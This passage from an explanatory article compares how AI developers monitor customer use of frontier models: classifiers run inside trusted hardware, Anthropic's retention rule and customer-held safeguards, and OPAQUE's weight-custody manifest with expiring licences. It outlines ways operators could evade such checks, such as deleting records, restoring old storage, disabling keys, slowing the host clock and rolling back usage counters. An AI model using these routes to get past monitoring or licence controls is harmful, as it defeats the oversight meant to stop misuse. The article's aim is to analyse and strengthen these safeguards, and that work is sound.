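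The customer would see 43 strange alerts and might ask why. Changing what a category means would be an abuse that is harder to notice. If an update made the classifier flag discussions of a planned merger as "financial misuse", the developer would learn which of its customers were planning one.

There is no evidence that OpenAI would do this. But a limit on what leaves the TEE protects customers only if they can also be sure of the program that decides what to send. CORDE's requirement to declare each disclosure beforehand would let customers see the alerts, but not why the classifier raised them.

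### Anthropic's 30-day rule, then and now

Anthropic first took the simpler approach of keeping the data. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, with the launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It applied to organisations with ZDR arrangements, including those using Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic already kept consumer conversations.

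AWS made the rule a technical condition in Bedrock, its service for using other companies' models. In June, its documentation showed Fable 5 as "unavailable" unless the customer's account allowed data sharing with the model's provider. This resembles a key release that fails closed, although it relies on an account setting instead of attestation. An advantage is that the customer can see which condition is unmet and decide whether to accept it.

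Many customers did not accept the rule. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its secret questions. An attested audit would suit such a tester well. The article also cites an August risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged that the rule could hurt its business if rivals did not adopt a similar one.

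As of late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still applies a 30-day minimum retention period by default to Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic then deletes the data unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep the data longer. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for a limited time, but Anthropic may change or withdraw this arrangement. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests.

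The permanent alternative is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced it on September 1, and it reached public beta in November. The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this data for signs of problems such as stolen logins or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

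| | Anthropic's default rule | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With Anthropic, for at least 30 days | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted at OpenAI |
| Who can read it, apart from the customer | Automated systems, and reviewers Anthropic approves | Automated systems | Automated systems |
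| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer, without the prompts or answers | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity |
| Status | In force | Public beta | Early testing in August, with a rollout planned for September |
| Published way to verify the monitoring code | None | None | None |

EFS sends its alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Pogorelec reports that the cloud company operates the safeguards on Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, so the content never leaves that company's systems. A bank that already trusts Amazon with its records may find this reassuring, but it still cannot check what the software does.

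Customer-managed keys do give the customer some evidence. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the customer's cloud provider logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key. If the monitor, which usually decrypts data once an hour, suddenly does so a thousand times, the customer can ask why. The log records that a program used the key, but not what the program did with the text.

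### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Keeping the data with the customer works best when the customer is honest. For example, if a thief steals a bank's login, or the bank's agent starts attacking outside systems, the bank will want to be alerted and has good reason to preserve the evidence.

A customer that is itself planning an attack can ignore the alert. It may also try to hide the attack from the monitor by deleting earlier records, restoring an old copy of the storage or disabling the encryption key. The service therefore has to stop answering when the monitor loses access to its data. To detect deletions, it also needs a record outside the customer's control, such as a running hash of all requests. Neither company's announcement explains how its system handles this.

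OpenAI's arrangement seems somewhat stronger here because OpenAI receives a signal regardless of what the customer does with its own signal. Anthropic's announcement does not make clear what Anthropic receives from EFS, though under its older ZDR agreements Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its rules.

### A hidden inspector that can change

Developers want such controls because their models can help with serious attacks. Once a customer runs the weights in its own building, nobody else can see if they are used that way. Developers also have a reason to keep the classifier secret, since an attacker with a copy could test requests against it until one passed.

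However, a secret program reads everything the customer writes, and it may change overnight. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* objects that Anthropic alone sets the scope and sensitivity of its guardrails, without real public governance. DeepLearning.AI's article notes that neither company has disclosed its criteria for what counts as unsafe or published an independent audit of its design. A pharmaceutical company could lose access mid-project if an update began treating ordinary toxicology as weapons research.

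Before these systems existed, Cheng, Contente and colleagues objected in *Reclaiming “Open AI”* (2024) that owners of closed services can filter inputs or change the model without users' consent. They proposed letting people run a model themselves while its owner kept some control over its use. Their objection would also apply to a compulsory classifier that came with the weights to a customer's own data centre.

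Asking each customer to approve every update would be fairer but too slow, because developers may need to respond to a new jailbreak within hours. A customer planning an attack would also refuse the update.

A better division would separate the gate from the classifier. The gate's code would be public, and the customer would have to approve any change to it. The gate would fix the list of alert categories, limit how many alerts can leave each day, and keep the classifier off the network. The developer could then replace the classifier's weights without the customer's approval, provided it recorded each new digest in a public log and an outside reviewer confidentially tested the new version soon afterwards. The gate's limits would restrict the harm a bad classifier could do. It could still block legitimate work, so customers would also need a quick appeal and the right to return to the previous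 version while the appeal is pending.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

A model owner that sends its weights to a customer needs a way to record such conditions and attach them to the weights. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published a proposed format for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

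The manifest identifies the weights and includes a policy that lists the approved measurements of the serving software and specifies the required hardware evidence, which can include evidence from a GPU. The builder, who owns the model, and the custodian, who operates the key service, both sign the manifest. It can also link to an OpenSSF model signature that shows who published the weights.

Key release follows the usual sequence of challenge, evidence and sealed key. The key service fixes in advance which manifest it will accept. Otherwise an attacker could write a more permissive policy, sign it with their own keys and submit it with the request.

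The owner could require a classifier by building it into the serving image and approving only that image's measurement. Siddique cautions that an approved program with a function for exporting weights can still export them. Similarly, if an approved image has a way to bypass the classifier, approval doesn't remove it.

The joint signature lets the custodian veto the policy. If the customer is the custodian, it can refuse a manifest whose classifier it dislikes, and the two sides may then deadlock, as NVIDIA's three parties could. If the custodian is another company, the customer may have no formal say. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), Siddique said that the manifest "protects the model from the customer".

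### What the developer preview has shown

The format is a vendor's proposal and has not reached version 1.0. OPAQUE's software kit includes an example that anyone can run. In Siddique's run, the key service released a placeholder key to a program with the approved measurement, then refused it to a program whose measurement was not on the list. The example uses invented attestation evidence and loads no model.

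The kit includes 91 tests, and the reference software passes all of them. The tests check the logic of signatures, key release, custody during operation and models derived from the original. They do not verify any GPU evidence cryptographically, and Siddique describes the result as a self-test, not an independent certification.

OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it had also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. Those runs are more relevant to a model owner than the 91 tests, but the owner would still have to repeat them on the machines it plans to use. The format also does not stop attacks such as TEE.fail.

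### Licences that run out

In NVIDIA's design, a machine that already has the weights in memory can keep running the model after the owner withdraws approval. OPAQUE's format addresses this by requiring the TEE to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it fails to renew, it must stop serving and wipe the key.

The owner has to choose how long an authorisation lasts. Suppose it lasts 24 hours and the server renews it every six:

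longest the model can run after the owner withdraws approval: 24 hours

shortest failure of the key service that could stop the model: 24 − 6 = 18 hours

With a one-hour authorisation and a renewal every 15 minutes, the owner could stop a stolen or misused copy within the hour. But a 45-minute fault at the key service could also stop every honest customer's copy. For a hospital, the longer period is clearly better. A very dangerous model might justify the shorter period, but it should then have at least two key services in different places.

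Expiry also depends on a clock. The operator controls the host, so if the TEE reads the time from the host, the operator can slow the clock and extend the licence. Siddique says that a suitable time source is needed, and warns that changing a program's state to "expired" does not prove that the key has gone from memory. The server also has to erase the decrypted weights, which remain in the GPU's memory after the key is wiped.

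Usage limits have a similar weakness. A licence might allow a million requests a month, partly to stop a customer from copying the model by training another one on its answers. If the server keeps the count on the operator's disk, the operator can restore an earlier copy of the disk and regain the requests used since then. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, includes this sort of rollback among the threats it addresses.

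One remedy is for the key service to authorize requests in batches of, say, 10,000. The server counts them in protected memory and must obtain a new batch when they run out. If the operator restarts the server, it loses the rest of its batch, so the operator gains nothing by restoring an earlier copy of the disk. According to the draft, limits of this kind cannot prevent all copying, because a customer may train a model on answers it was entitled to receive.

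### Losing the model

Whoever can stop a dangerous copy of a model can also interrupt the business of customers who rely on it. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models on the evening of June 12, 2026, after the US government intervened, and restored Fable 5 on July 1. Customers who had built on Fable 5 were without it for nearly three weeks.

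That was a hosted service, where customers expect some dependence on the supplier. Renewable licences would extend that dependence to models in customers' own buildings. Some of OPAQUE's intended customers want to keep a model in a "sovereign cloud", within their own country's jurisdiction. If the key service is abroad, a foreign company or its government could still switch the model off by refusing to renew the licence.

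A custodian in the customer's country could reduce this risk by operating the key service under a contract that lists the acceptable reasons for refusing renewal. Evidence of a stolen signing key or a serious vulnerability in the serving code would justify an immediate refusal. For an unpaid bill or a change in the owner's commercial plans, the customer should get months of notice and keep receiving renewals in the meantime. Owners of the most capable models may find this hard to accept, because they could not quickly stop a misuse that the contract does not cover.

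Before relying on the model, a customer should also test what happens when the server refuses to run it. The customer can let an authorisation lapse on a spare machine, check that the server stops cleanly, and see whether its staff can manage with an older model or without one.
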